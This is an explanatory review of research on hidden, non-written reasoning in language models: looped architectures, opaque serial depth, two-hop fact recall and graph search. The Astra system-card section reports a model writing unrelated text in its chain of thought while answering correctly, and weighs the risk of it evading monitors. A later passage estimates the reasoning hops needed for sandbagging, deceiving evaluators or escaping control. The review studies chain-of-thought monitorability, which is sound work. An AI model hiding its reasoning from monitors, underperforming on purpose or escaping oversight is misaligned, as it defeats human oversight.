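Running all of Gemma 3 27B's layers three times for each token would raise its opaque depth to about 35,000. Feeding back its hidden state for 1,000 steps would raise it to nearly 12 million. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning instead, its opaque depth would stay at or below 11,662, because every token is readable.

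For a recurrent network, the length of the text soon matters far more to the depth than the number of layers. This depth is again an upper bound. Some recurrent networks are much shallower because their updates are simple enough to combine in pairs, like the cup swaps. The looped formula assumes that the first round at one token cannot use the last round's output from earlier tokens. Some looped designs allow this to save memory. An opaque path can then continue from token to token, so depth grows with the length of the text however few rounds there are.

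All these figures depend on what counts as readable. The two groups who have worked on this most closely disagree about methods that feed a blend of several likely tokens back into the model instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends never appear in the human text a model learns from and have no clear equivalent in language.

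Text diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise the draft over several rounds, so they can replace a wrong answer where a standard model could only add a correction. If every draft counts as readable, the opaque depth is that of a single round. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a reader can see the answer change from 8 to 7 between drafts and still not know why. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one such model keeps most of the transparency of a written chain of thought, but warns that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make later models more opaque.

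### Written steps against hidden ones

Some computations can be done in fewer hidden steps than written ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a computation as a graph in which each operation points to the ones that need its result. A model that writes its reasoning can work through the graph one operation at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the graph's size. A looped or hidden-state model can do all the operations on one level at once, so the number of rounds grows only with the graph's depth. For example, finding the largest of 1,152 numbers by comparing them in pairs takes 1,151 comparisons on 11 levels, which means roughly 1,151 written steps or 11 hidden ones.

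The two kinds of model also differ in the problems they can solve. A model that writes about log n steps on an input of length n can solve only problems in TC0. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, cite a proof that looping about log n times is enough to decide whether a route connects two points in a network, a problem that most theorists believe lies outside TC0.

These results count steps, not total computation. The hidden states must be wide enough to hold every intermediate result at a given level, so the model must grow with the problem, and a looped model processes the whole text again in each round. The advantage also shrinks when each operation needs the result of the one before. In a search that picks the next option only after the previous one fails, almost all the operations must run in sequence, so doing the search in hidden states would take about as many rounds as writing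 it out would take steps.

Written reasoning has its own advantage because it can use randomness. Software usually picks tokens partly at random, while the hidden steps in this comparison are deterministic. Xu and Sato show that random choices let a model estimate how many solutions certain problems have, even where counting them exactly with hidden steps would be intractable.

### How looped models do in practice

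Rodkin and colleagues let their four-layer transformer repeat its layers and learn when to stop, a version of the stopping rule that an ordinary forward pass lacks. With this change, the model could predict only about one row further ahead. Training it to write out the intermediate rows made it nearly perfect up to four rows ahead, though this training also supplied the correct intermediate rows. With reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, it could predict three rows ahead.

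A larger test came in November 2026, when the American company Thinking Machines Lab released a looped model small enough to run on a laptop. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) explains that the model runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company also trained a research version with an adjustable number of loops and measured its time horizon, which is the length of task a model can manage, based on how long the task takes a person. Without a chain of thought, the time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass through the middle layers to 37 seconds with three.

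On a test of serial reasoning, the research version kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as in training. It did not improve on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on the number of parameters. Its written reasoning got shorter with more loops but stayed legible. Looping therefore adds some serial reasoning, but 37 seconds of human work is still very little for a model that can complete long programming tasks when it writes and uses tools.

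### Does any frontier model use loops?

The public evidence of looping in frontier models concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The claim began with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which appeared shortly before the model's release. OpenAI has not published a technical description that would settle the matter. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's. Astra probably loops some of its layers, but outsiders don't know how many or how often.

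Looping may matter less than total depth. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that repeating layers does not by itself suppress a chain of thought, and that a larger ordinary model may also need to write less. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* similarly compares 32 layers run twice with 64 layers run once. It also raises the worry, specific to looped models, that a company could train a model with many loops, release it with few, and later increase the number with almost no effort. The ten-loop result from Thinking Machines Lab makes this more plausible, since that model still improved when run with more loops than it had trained with.

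### Why it matters that the steps are readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems that can do long serial reasoning but have low opaque serial depth. If a task needs more sequential steps than fit into one pass, the model has to write out some intermediate results as text, where a person or another model can check them. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and report depth for this reason, and they note that a company can calculate it from a model's design and training plan before training starts.

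The argument shows only that the information must pass through tokens. People can understand those tokens because models first learn to use them by imitating human writing, and enough reinforcement learning could make them harder to understand. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave such training out of their measure, so a model with a low score could still have an unreadable chain of thought. A task that fits within one pass may also leave no trace in the text.

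OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, mostly because Astra writes shorter and less informative chains of thought. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI told the models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning, Astra complied in 61% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

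Answering that question requires recalling a fact, with little or no serial reasoning. When a task did require reasoning, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide that reasoning inside unrelated text. The company infers that the risk of Astra evading its monitors may be largely limited to harmful tasks that Astra can complete without a chain of thought.

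## Two-hop questions: when the first answer arrives too late

Recalling a single fact takes one look-up, which a model can usually do in one forward pass. A two-hop question takes two, and the second can't begin until the first has produced a result. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity because he connects the two facts, although the question never names him. If the model writes "John Lennon" first, it has only a one-fact question left, but if it has to answer immediately, it must do both look-ups in order in a single pass.

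### One question, layer by layer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) described this process in *Hopping Too Late*. In the early layers, the hidden state at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon. Attention in the middle layers carries information about him to the last position, "is". In later layers, the hidden state there comes to represent Yoko Ono, and the model outputs her name.

The second look-up can fail even when the model has learned both facts. Transformers store much of their factual knowledge in the weights of their feedforward networks, and these weights differ from layer to layer. In an invented example, layers 10 to 18 of a 32-layer model hold the fact about Lennon's spouse, but information identifying Lennon reaches the last position only at layer 20. The pass cannot return to the earlier layers, so the model will get the question wrong unless a later layer holds another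 copy of the fact.

Even when a question involves a single fact, information about the thing it names is present early but takes many layers to reach the last position, where the model produces its answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) tested this by copying hidden states between prompts that ask for the same kind of fact about different things. In early and middle layers, copying the state at the thing's name carried its identity over in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for the state at the last position. In late layers, the figures were 2% to 4% at the name and 88% to 97% at the last position.

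### Reading the bridge entity

To test their account, Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model can sometimes get such a question right without making either hop, so they removed questions that it still answered correctly with a part missing. They used prompts like "The spouse of the performer is" to detect models that guess a famous name, and "The spouse of Imagine is" to detect a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono. This left between 70,000 and 74,000 questions for each of six open-weight models. From these they sampled questions that the model got right, and others that it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

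They then used Patchscopes, a method in which a model describes one of its own hidden states. The researchers copy the state into a second prompt, which lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. If the model continues with John Lennon, they count the state as representing him. The test is lenient because they tried every layer of the second prompt and sampled three continuations each time. Even so, they found the bridge entity at the end of the first hop in only 41% to 78% of questions, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly.

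When the bridge entity did appear, it usually came before the answer. In LLaMA 3 70B, which has 80 layers, it first appeared at layer 27 on average in questions the model got right, and the final answer appeared at the last position at layer 31.

They used back-patching to test why the other questions failed. They recorded a hidden state from a late layer, ran the same question again, and put that state into an earlier layer at the same position. The pass then continued as usual, so layers that had originally run before the late result was available could now process it. They tried this at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and at the last position ("is"), and counted a failed question as rescued if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer.

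| Model | Layers | Bridge first appears, correct answers | Bridge first appears, failures | Rescued by patching at "Imagine" | Rescued by patching at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
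| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

If lateness causes the failures, the bridge entity should appear later in questions the model gets wrong. It did in four of the six models, by between 0.2 and 3 layers. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, and one of those, Pythia 6.9B, had the highest rescue rate. Something other than a late first hop must explain many of Pythia's failures.

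### How much the 66% proves

The rescue rates also depend on choosing a pair of layers separately for each question, after seeing which pair worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. If each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed for 63% of questions. Real pairs are not independent, and accidental successes may be much rarer, but the example shows why the rescue rates need a baseline. Biran and colleagues' main results include no comparison with random hidden states or states from unrelated questions, and no test in which a pair is chosen on one set of questions and tried on another.

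Back-patching succeeds mostly when the target layer is early and almost never when it is late, which is expected if the state needs enough remaining layers to pass through. But any disturbance affects the answer more when it comes early, so the pattern would look similar if some of the successes were accidental. Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a way to analyse models and say it is not yet a practical method for improving answers.

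Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, comes closer to a control with a different intervention. Shi asked models questions such as who is the head of state of the country a person is a citizen of. At the end of the phrase describing the country, Shi replaced the hidden state with the one the same model produces when it reads the country's name in a neutral sentence. In two models, doing this in early to middle layers raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, compared with 22–34% when the question named the country outright. The replacement failed in late layers.

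Shi also compared inserting correct and incorrect entities in models trained on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship. Inserting the correct country raised accuracy from 21–28% to 35–55%, but accuracy never exceeded 20% with the old country or an unrelated one. The second look-up therefore needs the right bridge entity by roughly the middle of the network. This supports Biran and colleagues' explanation, though it doesn't show how many of their rescues were accidental.

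### Running the same layers again

Small models trained from scratch show more directly that later layers can lack a fact that earlier layers have. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 entities, along with two-hop questions that used only 95% of those facts. The model succeeded on new questions when the second fact came from that 95%, but accuracy stayed near chance when it came from the other 5%, even though the model could recall that fact when asked about it alone.

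The lower layers found the bridge entity correctly. But when the model recalled a single fact, those layers did the whole look-up and the upper layers only converted the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up the remaining 5% of facts.

The researchers then built a looped version, in which the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four. It was no deeper than the original, but the second half of the pass could look up anything the lower layers could. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both did. On real facts from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%. Looping has a similar effect to back-patching, but it is built into the model, so nobody has to pick the best layers for each question.

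### A dispute about the order

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, dispute that models work through the hops in order. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last position by layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity was not readable at the subject of the question until layer 5.6.

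On average, two-hop questions followed the usual order, with the bridge entity appearing at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. But among questions where Patchscopes could read both, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the final answer, which can serve as an early guess. Attention in later layers then selects the fact that answers the question. On this view, back-patching works because it makes the early layers more likely to recall the answer. Liu and colleagues did not run back-patching themselves, and because both accounts predict that it will help, its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

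Liu and colleagues' readings show that an answer can be present early, but not that the model relies on it. A hidden state might contain a name just because the subject is associated with it. They selected questions by whether the model answered them and their parts correctly, and they don't describe a filter like the one that removed "The spouse of Imagine is". Corrupting early hidden states affected Llama 3's answers much less near the end of the question than at the subject. The effect near the end was stronger in GPT-J, an older and weaker model. Yet in GPT-J the first bridge entity still came before the final answer on average, even with four hops.

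Shi's experiments also suggest that answers to two-hop questions usually depend on the bridge. Shi trained models to combine a changed fact with familiar ones. Putting the old bridge entity back then cut their accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. The ordered account is therefore better supported for two hops, but with four, models may rely more on association.

### Combining invented facts

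With real facts, it is hard to rule out that the model saw the answer to the whole question during training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as one in which Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts.

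The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four could recall the new facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

A late first hop can't explain such a complete failure. Balesni and colleagues point out that if a model stored its facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so accuracy should be around 50%. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still failed. That test was imperfect because the training also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts.

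The models did much better when one of the facts was familiar. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that connected fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions such as who created her favorite language. The model got about 20% right when answering immediately, compared with about 65% when the question named the real thing, as in "Who created Scala?" No document could have contained the answers about the fictional people, so the model must have combined the facts itself. It also had some success with two invented facts if they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt.

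Balesni and colleagues suspect that the hidden state that produces the name Hay may not work as a starting point for looking up facts about Hay. The model learns to output the name when it learns whom Russ married, but to start a look-up from it when it learns where Hay was born.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) found direct evidence of this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They copied the hidden state from the end of the first look-up into the place where the second look-up takes the bridge entity's name as input. For facts the model had not been trained to combine, this never produced the answer. After they added training examples that map the bridge entity to itself, the model could answer two-hop questions.

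Shi found the same mismatch in larger models. After ordinary training on a person's new citizenship, a model could name the new country but often failed to name its head of state. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state for "the country of citizenship" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Shi then changed the training to pull this state toward the state produced by the new country's name.

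With that change, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 30% to 71%, higher than the 54% it had scored on the same chains with its original facts. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49% on the test that combines invented and familiar facts. The change added no layers to either model, so much of the failure came from how training had stored the facts. But Shi's questions always included one familiar fact, so they don't show whether the method would work for two invented ones.

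### What newer models can answer immediately

For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wanted questions that used real facts but whose answers a model was unlikely to have memorized. One asks for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5% on the test.

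GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added filler tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Since filler adds no layers, the improvement must come from extra parallel computation. Gemini's scores are also less certain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer himself and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. He estimates a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores.

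Another of Greenblatt's comparisons shows how much harder it is for a model to do look-ups one after another. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when it had to add two numbers it can look up at the same time, such as the atomic number of uranium and Leonhard Euler's age at death. On similar questions where it had to name the element with the sum as its atomic number, its accuracy was only 7.3%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the extra step lowered accuracy from 89% to 36%.

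Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts. With the question and tables repeated, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This fits Biran and colleagues' account, because attention can bring in information from the prompt at any layer, while a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. Matching entries in a table is also easier than recalling an obscure fact, which may explain some of the improvement.

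Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives a model three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model must combine two of these statements to work out someone's birth year. Guessing is right a third of the time, and most models scored close to that. Only the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, showed signs of the ability, and adding 500 tokens of background text mostly erased those signs.

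OpenAI's Astra goes well beyond the models that Greenblatt tested. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, put 24 questions to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least 20 times each, and told both to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. One set of questions starts from a capital city and goes to the inventor whose name its airport bears, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the chain longer by describing the city less and less directly:

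| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal, and one person wrote the questions, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also reports a clear improvement on multi-hop look-ups within a broader set of tasks.

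Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the difference, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information has likened Astra to a published looped design. OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater intelligence, but Subramani finds that explanation too vague.

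If Subramani is right, it matters less that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The looped eight-layer model was no deeper than the standard one, yet it could combine facts that the standard one could not. Counting serial steps doesn't distinguish repeated layers from new ones, even though only repeating a layer lets the model use a late result to look up facts stored in that layer.

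Nobody knows how many hops a harmful plan would take. Subramani guesses that a model would need zero to three hops to deliberately do badly on a test, and many more to escape human control. Multi-hop trivia questions may be a poor guide to whether a model could do either. Balesni and colleagues note that a model reasoning about how to deceive its evaluators might find most of the facts it needs in its prompt, or have them stored more prominently than trivia.

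## Finding a path through a tree or graph: search done in parallel

A two-hop question tests a model's memory as well as the number of steps it can take. Researchers can remove memory from the test by using meaningless facts and putting all of them in the prompt. They usually do this with a graph, a set of points (vertices) connected by arrows (edges). The prompt lists the edges in random order and names a start and a goal, and the model has to find a route from the start to the goal.

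To find a path through a graph, a person would follow the arrows from the start and return to the last fork after a dead end. A network that has to name the first step immediately cannot do that, but small transformers trained on this task can still find the path using methods that don't require backtracking.

### Climbing from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic…*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees, which are graphs whose branches spread from one root and never rejoin. Each tree had 16 vertices, and no vertex had more than two children. The model received the edges, the root and a goal at the tip of a branch, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

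At each fork, the model has to choose a child before it has written anything about where that branch leads. It chooses correctly by working backward from the goal. Each vertex in a tree has only one parent, so the route up from the goal never involves a choice.

For each edge from A to B in the list, the first layer copies A into the hidden state at B, so a later layer that looks up B also gets B's parent. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The second layer looks up the edge that ends at the goal and adds the goal's parent to the hidden state at the last position. The third layer adds the grandparent, and so on. Six layers can therefore climb five edges, and L layers can climb L − 1.

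To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues took pairs of trees that shared the vertex a certain number of edges above the goal but otherwise differed. They then replaced the output of the layer responsible for that vertex with its output on the other tree. If the layer only supplies the vertex, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

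On longer paths, the model runs out of layers before the climb reaches the root. It partly makes up for this by running other climbs at the same time, each from a different vertex, at positions that have no other use, such as the commas between edges. If the last position holds the path B→C→G, where G is the goal, and a comma holds A→E→B, a later layer can join the two at B. Disrupting the hidden states at these spare positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a large effect on longer ones.

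The model also has a rule of thumb for when this isn't enough. Its last two layers favor children of the current vertex that have children of their own, since a vertex without children leads no further. This is only an informed guess. If it is correct, the path gets one edge closer to the goal, and the next forward pass can start again from there. The model can't undo a wrong guess, because it writes only the path and has no way to take a step back.

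### Doubling the reach at each layer

Climbing one edge per layer is slow. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) describes a faster method found in small transformers trained on more general graphs. In these graphs, a vertex can have several parents, but the arrows never form a loop. The models had to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal.

They call the method path merging. The hidden state at each vertex holds a set of other vertices, either those it can reach or those that can reach it. In each layer, a vertex copies the set held by another vertex at the far edge of its own set and merges the two sets. If both sets cover the same number of steps, the merged set covers twice as many.

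Take a path of eight edges that runs from A, the start, through B, C, D and so on to I, the goal. If each vertex stores the vertices that can reach it, the set at I grows like this:

| Layer | I copies the set at | Set at I afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | H, I | 1 |
| 2 | H | G, H, I | 2 |
| 3 | G | E, F, G, H, I | 4 |
| 4 | E | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I | 8 |

The fourth layer can add four edges at once because the earlier layers were also building E's set, which already goes back to A. Saparov and colleagues observed the same jumps of one, one, two and four vertices in one of their trained models. Climbing one edge per layer would take nine layers, including the first, which prepares the list.

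Suppose A also points to P, which leads to a dead end. The model builds the sets for the vertices on that branch during the same four layers. The first step must go to a vertex that A points to and that is in the set at I. A points to both B and P, but only B is in that set.

The model therefore never enters the dead end and has nothing to undo. Unlike a backtracking solver, which follows one branch at a time, path merging extends all branches together and abandons none. It needs a hidden state at every vertex wide enough to hold a whole set, and it stops when the layers run out, even if the goal is one edge further on. As with combining cup swaps in pairs, the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the distance.

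Saparov and colleagues tested whether the models worked this way on 2,000 graphs. For each graph, they changed individual attention weights, recorded which changes affected the answer, and traced the information that each important weight carried. Path merging explained almost all the examples in the trained models, and the same analysis did not find it in an untrained network. However, the trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, probably because they had more layers than the task required. One model worked backward from the goal, while another seemed to work forward in some layers and backward in others.

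### How many steps fit into L layers

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, calculated how far this kind of merging can go. In their task, the prompt contains pairs of numbers such as (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) in some order, followed by a starting number. The model has to say which number it reaches after a fixed number of steps. They assume that the first layer links the two numbers in each pair, and that in every later layer a position can take in the contents of any earlier position that shares a number with it. Under these rules, the largest number of steps that L layers can handle is between

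2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2

The exact number depends on the order of the pairs. If they appear in sequence, pieces of the chain merge two at a time, so the reach roughly doubles with each layer. In the most favorable order, a position can merge with a piece on each side at once, so the amount of information triples. Only about half of it is useful, because the rest concerns the part of the chain before the starting number.

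The formulas give three to four steps for three layers and 31 to 121 for six. Tian and colleagues trained three-layer models that solved 99.6% of three-step problems, but only when the hidden state had at least 512 numbers. With 64 numbers, accuracy was 9.6%, which shows how much parallel search depends on width. Accuracy was 46% on four-step problems and 25% on five-step problems.

These limits apply to one way of solving the problem, and other methods can get around them. Both formulas give a single step for two layers. But in *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer models to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten vertices, whose edges could be followed in either direction. The models reached 99.4% accuracy, and the researchers found no evidence that they traced paths step by step.

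The first layer gives each edge a hidden state that reflects its place in the whole graph, so nearby edges have similar hidden states. The second layer compares edges at the current vertex with edges at the goal, and the model picks a next step that brings it closer, rather than tracing a whole route. Cohen and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that does the same thing, and it got 99.3% right. The method is approximate, and the models made most of their mistakes when several paths were almost as short as the best one. Graphs of ten vertices also leave little room for long wrong turns.

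### What training finds

A network with enough layers for path merging may still not learn it. Saparov and colleagues found that whether a network does depends heavily on the graphs used in training. They measured difficulty by how many steps a model must look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones, and trained six-layer models on 883 million graphs with up to 41 vertices.

One model was trained on ordinary random graphs, in which one or two steps of look-ahead are nearly always enough. It did badly on harder graphs, even at distances such as five steps that occasionally came up in training. A second model was trained on star-shaped graphs and did reasonably well on some other kinds. The third was trained on graphs designed so that all distances up to 20 steps were equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. It was almost perfect on every kind of graph tested. When this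 training was limited to 12 steps, the model could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer, although the same network had learned to handle 20 when its training included distances that long.

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on 236 million examples, with 14 random initializations for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. Path merging could in principle let eight layers search up to 128 edges away, so a lack of layers probably doesn't explain these failures.

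Adding parameters did not help either. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but a network's size had no clear relationship to how much training it needed to find the correct one. Switching to the position encoding more common in current language models made no difference. The pattern was much the same when the researchers expressed each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus."

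Saparov and colleagues take this to suggest that future transformers will not learn to search from standard training. That is a strong conclusion to draw from very small networks trained only on graphs, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. Their results do show that training can fail to find weights that would let a network search.

### The path-star task

The clearest example of this gap is the path-star task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024). The task uses a graph in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a center. The model is given the edges, the center and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write that path starting from the center. Only the first step requires a choice, since the paths don't fork after that, and the choice is easy to make by following the edges back from the goal.

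Standard training makes this task much harder than it looks. A language model learns to predict each token of a correct answer given the correct tokens before it. It can therefore predict the third vertex on the path by following the only edge that leads on from the second, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse who tapped out answers to sums and stopped when his coach unwittingly signaled that he had reached the right number.

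The shortcut soon works for every vertex except the first, so predicting the later vertices no longer trains the model to work backward. The model has to learn the whole backward route from a single token, the first vertex. Suppose the route takes four steps and training could try ten operations at each, giving 10,000 combinations. Even with three of the four operations right, the answer is no better than a guess, so training gets no signal that it is getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

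The researchers trained a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 graphs. All of them learned to reproduce the training answers, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which is right about 20% of the time when there are five paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even when it did not lead to the goal.

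The models did far better when they had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Some also learned to write it in the original order on easier graphs when the researchers hid the earlier vertices during training, which made the shortcut impossible. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, so the failure comes from how the models learn.

### Small changes that make it learnable

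Later work supports this conclusion. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position. On star graphs with two paths of five vertices, accuracy never rose above 50% with ordinary training. Training models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples. The models still wrote one token at a time when tested, so only the training was different.

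Huang and colleagues also examined a simplified two-layer model. After training with the extra token, its first layer attended to the goal and its second layer found the vertex before the goal, which is a short version of Brinkmann's climb. The training also helped with a harder problem, choosing true or false for each variable in a set so that every condition in a list holds. Models that had to answer immediately solved 10% of these problems after ordinary training and 87% after training to predict seven tokens at a time.

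Predicting extra tokens may not be enough for larger stars. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), this method failed on stars with five paths of length five, but training a model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear gave perfect accuracy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy on every star it tested, with models trained to predict their own next hidden state.

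Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that even ordinary next-token training can work after minor changes to the examples. These changes included naming a random vertex on the correct path as the goal instead of always naming the last one, mixing paths of different lengths, and hiding some of the earlier vertices. Without such changes, the models failed even on graphs with nine vertices.

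Frydenlund argues that the shortcut is not the main problem, since some of these changes leave it available. All of them give the model easier versions of the same task, such as finding a goal two steps away before one four steps away. This would explain why Saparov's models could learn to search, since their training graphs covered many distances. It also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that ordinary training starts to work on trees that fork at every step. The shortcut doesn't work on such trees, but each later choice is also a shorter version of the first.

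One of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the hard part is following the paths rather than choosing between them. He had models first write the two ends of every path in the star, which requires following edges but not choosing a path. They learned to list the vertices next to the center but usually couldn't match each one to the far end of its path. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task.

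None of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the stars grew, and he tested only up to five paths of 15 vertices. He also warns against treating graph puzzles as a stand-in for search in general. The vertices in these puzzles are arbitrary labels, but the meanings of words in ordinary text may make it easier to see which step leads to which.

### Writing the search out

A model that can write intermediate steps can do a depth-first search in its text, one vertex at a time. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for this, and a computer has checked their proofs.

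In this construction, the first layer copies each token into the position after it, so every written vertex is stored with the one before it. The second layer has two attention heads. One head gives a high score to every vertex the current vertex points to, and cancels the score of any that already appear in the text. The other head gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The model writes the vertex with the highest score.

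Suppose A points to P and B, P is a dead end, and the model has written "A P". No unvisited vertex follows P, so A has the highest score and the model writes "A" again. P is already in the text, which cancels its score, so the model writes "B" next. This is backtracking, but it takes several forward passes, each of which makes only one move.

A single layer can do this only if the amount of information it can deliver to one position grows with the square of the number of vertices. With two layers, that amount has to grow only slightly faster than the number of vertices.

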